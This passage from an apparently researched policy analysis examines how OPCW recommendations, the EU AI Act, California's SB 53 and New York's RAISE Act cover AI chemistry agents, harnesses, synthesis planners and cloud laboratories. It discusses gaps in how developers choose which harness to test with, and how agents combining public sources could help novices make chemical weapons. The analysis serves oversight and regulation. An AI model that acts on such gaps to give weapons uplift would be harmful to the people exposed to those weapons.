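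Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own inspections, staff and training, such as using AI to process the declarations that governments submit. The most concrete recommendation about work outside the organisation is to list companies and projects that offer AI synthesis planning, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. The OPCW would contact the vendors to explain the risks. The group specified that the list would not be an endorsement.

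Another recommendation is to give national authorities a set of warning signs, including unusual patterns of queries, anonymised access for sensitive work and rapid testing of new precursors. These signs are sensible, but drug companies also test new compounds rapidly, and usually only the vendor can see the queries. The signs would help an authority only if vendors kept records and had a reason to share them.

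The group also wants the OPCW to explore using the same kind of software to look for unlisted relatives of known weapons and for ways of making weapons from uncontrolled chemicals. This could reveal gaps in the schedules before an attacker finds them. The results would themselves be hazardous, so the OPCW would have to guard them closely.

The OPCW acknowledges in the report that it has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, and proposes instead to contribute to certification standards and take part in international discussions. This is because the treaty places obligations on governments, which then place them on companies. According to the OPCW's checklist for legislators, for example, a chemical manufacturer must give its national authority the information needed for declarations about scheduled chemicals. The declaration system covers chemicals and plants, but not language models or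 the results of their safety tests.

Sofi (2026) concludes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the OPCW can't make a private company in San Francisco submit its model tests for review. He is right, but the OPCW's member governments could require it. Under Article VII they choose their own measures for enforcing the Convention, and nothing in it stops them from adding duties for AI developers.

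So far the OPCW has left that choice to them. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a set of slides from April 2026, describes the group's work as purely scientific and technical, with political questions left to the Director-General and the member states. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain has since asked for the Convention's verification system to keep up with technology, including through the 2028 review conference.

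### Whether AI laws cover the model or the whole agent

The main laws on advanced AI place duties on the model's developer. The five-harness study gives a reason to doubt that this is enough, since GPT-5.2's compliance with harmful requests depended heavily on software that other groups had written.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to dealing with this. It places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk. Under the code's safety and security chapter, the risks that every signatory must assess include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The chapter covers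 accidents as well as attacks, including cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for people who intend harm.

The chapter applies to models, but it treats access to tools as a source of risk, and under it, developers should also consider the software that people may build around a model. It also sets a standard for elicitation, the methods testers use to bring out what a model can do, such as better prompts, more computing time, tools and "scaffolding" (another word for a harness). The tests should match what a realistic attacker could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. A multiple-choice chemistry test without tools, like the one in Reflection AI's report, would probably not meet that standard by itself.

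Even so, the developer chooses which harness to use for testing. OpenAI could have tested GPT-5.2 only in STELLA, found no increase in harmful compliance and missed the increase in DrugAgent.

The people who build a harness may have no duties under these rules. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Adding a harness doesn't change the model's weights, so it uses no training compute. The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. An academic chemistry agent could therefore fall outside the Act, even though the company that made its underlying model remains covered.

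The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models may be the most useful for assessing chemical risks, because the Commission's experts could connect a model to synthesis software and see how that changes what it can do.

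California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers of these models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, including expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

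This definition excludes most laboratory accidents. It also excludes a poisoning that harmed ten people, however much an AI agent had contributed. The threshold makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but it leaves out the smaller chemical attacks that a lone novice is most likely to manage.

SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model itself did not contribute materially. This could matter a great deal for chemistry agents. Most of ChemToolAgent's skill at specialised tasks came from its chemistry programs, so a developer could argue that the programs, rather than the model, contributed materially to the harm. A model probably does contribute materially when it picks and operates programs for someone who couldn't have used them, but a court might still ask how much difference that made.

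SB 53 holds each large developer to its own framework and doesn't set a standard for elicitation like the EU code's. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions. If a company's framework doesn't commit it to testing its models with tools, skipping those tests doesn't violate the framework. The scores reflect written commitments in 2025, so actual practice may have been better or worse, and companies have revised their frameworks since.

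New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow SB 53 closely, including the definition of catastrophic risk, so it probably has the same gaps.

SB 53 names chemical weapons and requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and signatories of the EU code report theirs to the AI Office. Sofi therefore goes too far when he claims that none of these laws specifically addresses the tests that companies run for weapons risks. He has a stronger case when he complains that the results don't go to the OPCW, the institution that knows most about chemical weapons. The OPCW gets them only if a company or a government shares them.

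### Public information that an agent puts together

SB 53 makes an exception for a model's output if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The idea, which is close to uplift, is that a developer shouldn't be responsible for a danger that would exist without its product.

The exception is easy to apply to a standalone model that repeats a textbook, but harder to apply to an agent that reads 20 pages and writes one plan. The exception could cover the whole plan because every fact in it is public, or only if somebody has already published something like the plan itself. The second reading fits the wording better, since the word "form" would add little if it were enough for each separate fact to be available. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

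| What the agent does | Does the exception probably apply? |
|---|---|
| Repeats what one public page contains | Yes |
| Summarises or translates that page | Usually |
| Combines scattered facts into a plan that nobody has published | No, on the second reading |
| Works out why the user's own experiment failed | No, unless the same advice is public |
| Sends commands to a laboratory | No, because this is an action and not information |

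The second reading also fits the evidence that combining public sources can itself be a real help to a novice. A developer could use a measure like *SciHazard*'s novelty score to decide whether a plan is "substantially similar" to what was already public.

The drawback is that much legitimate work, such as a toxicologist's review of a dangerous compound, consists of combining public sources. But failing to qualify for the exception doesn't make an output illegal. The developer only has to consider the output when assessing catastrophic risk, and it must still meet the rest of the definition, including the threshold of 50 people.

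The EU code has no exception worded this way. Its test is whether a model significantly lowers barriers, so a developer can cite the availability of information as evidence that the model adds little, and the AI Office can disagree.

### Dividing the duties

The case for putting duties on developers is that one company's decision affects everyone who uses its model. Developers can also run tests that nobody else can, such as on a version without refusal training. Sofi wants them to submit their evaluations for chemical and other weapons to an outside body qualified to assess them, under rules that bind the whole industry. He points to Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a commitment to pause development on the grounds that such promises don't work if competitors make none.

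The main objection is that a developer doesn't control what other people attach to its model. It can't test every harness, and once it has published the model's weights it can't monitor its users. This is a good argument against making developers answer for every misuse, but a weaker one against requiring them to test with a few typical sets of chemistry tools, because these sets are public and the five-harness study ran them on four models.

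A synthesis planner receives the actual chemical structure and a cloud laboratory receives the order, so their providers know things that a model developer may not. The OPCW's working group suggests that vendors of synthesis software could verify users' identities, screen for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test their products for dangerous abilities before release. It borrowed these ideas largely from work on biological tools. It also describes controls on access and job submission as a growing part of oversight for remote laboratories, where screening is still uneven.

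But some synthesis planners are open source and run on the user's own computer, where no provider can check how they are used. Strict rules for commercial services could burden honest chemists and push everyone else towards the open-source planners. This objection is much weaker for cloud laboratories, because users can't run a laboratory on their own computers. Governments could reasonably start by regulating cloud laboratories and hosted services that plan syntheses for anyone who signs up.

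Chemical suppliers control materials that an attacker needs with or without AI. Many already have legal duties for scheduled chemicals. A check at the point of sale works the same way whether the buyer's plan came from an AI agent, a handler or a book. It would also cover people who run open-weight models at home, where no AI company can monitor their use.

Requiring suppliers to do extra checks on every buyer would be expensive and would rarely find anyone, because most useful chemicals have very large numbers of innocent buyers. Controls on a short list of chemicals are cheaper, but software that searches for alternative routes could lead a buyer to chemicals that aren't on the list. The OPCW's proposed search for such routes could help if governments used it to update their controls without publishing the reasons. Even a perfect list would miss a customer who never buys the chemical because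 a remote laboratory already has it in stock. That laboratory is then the supplier, and should have a supplier's duties as well as its own.
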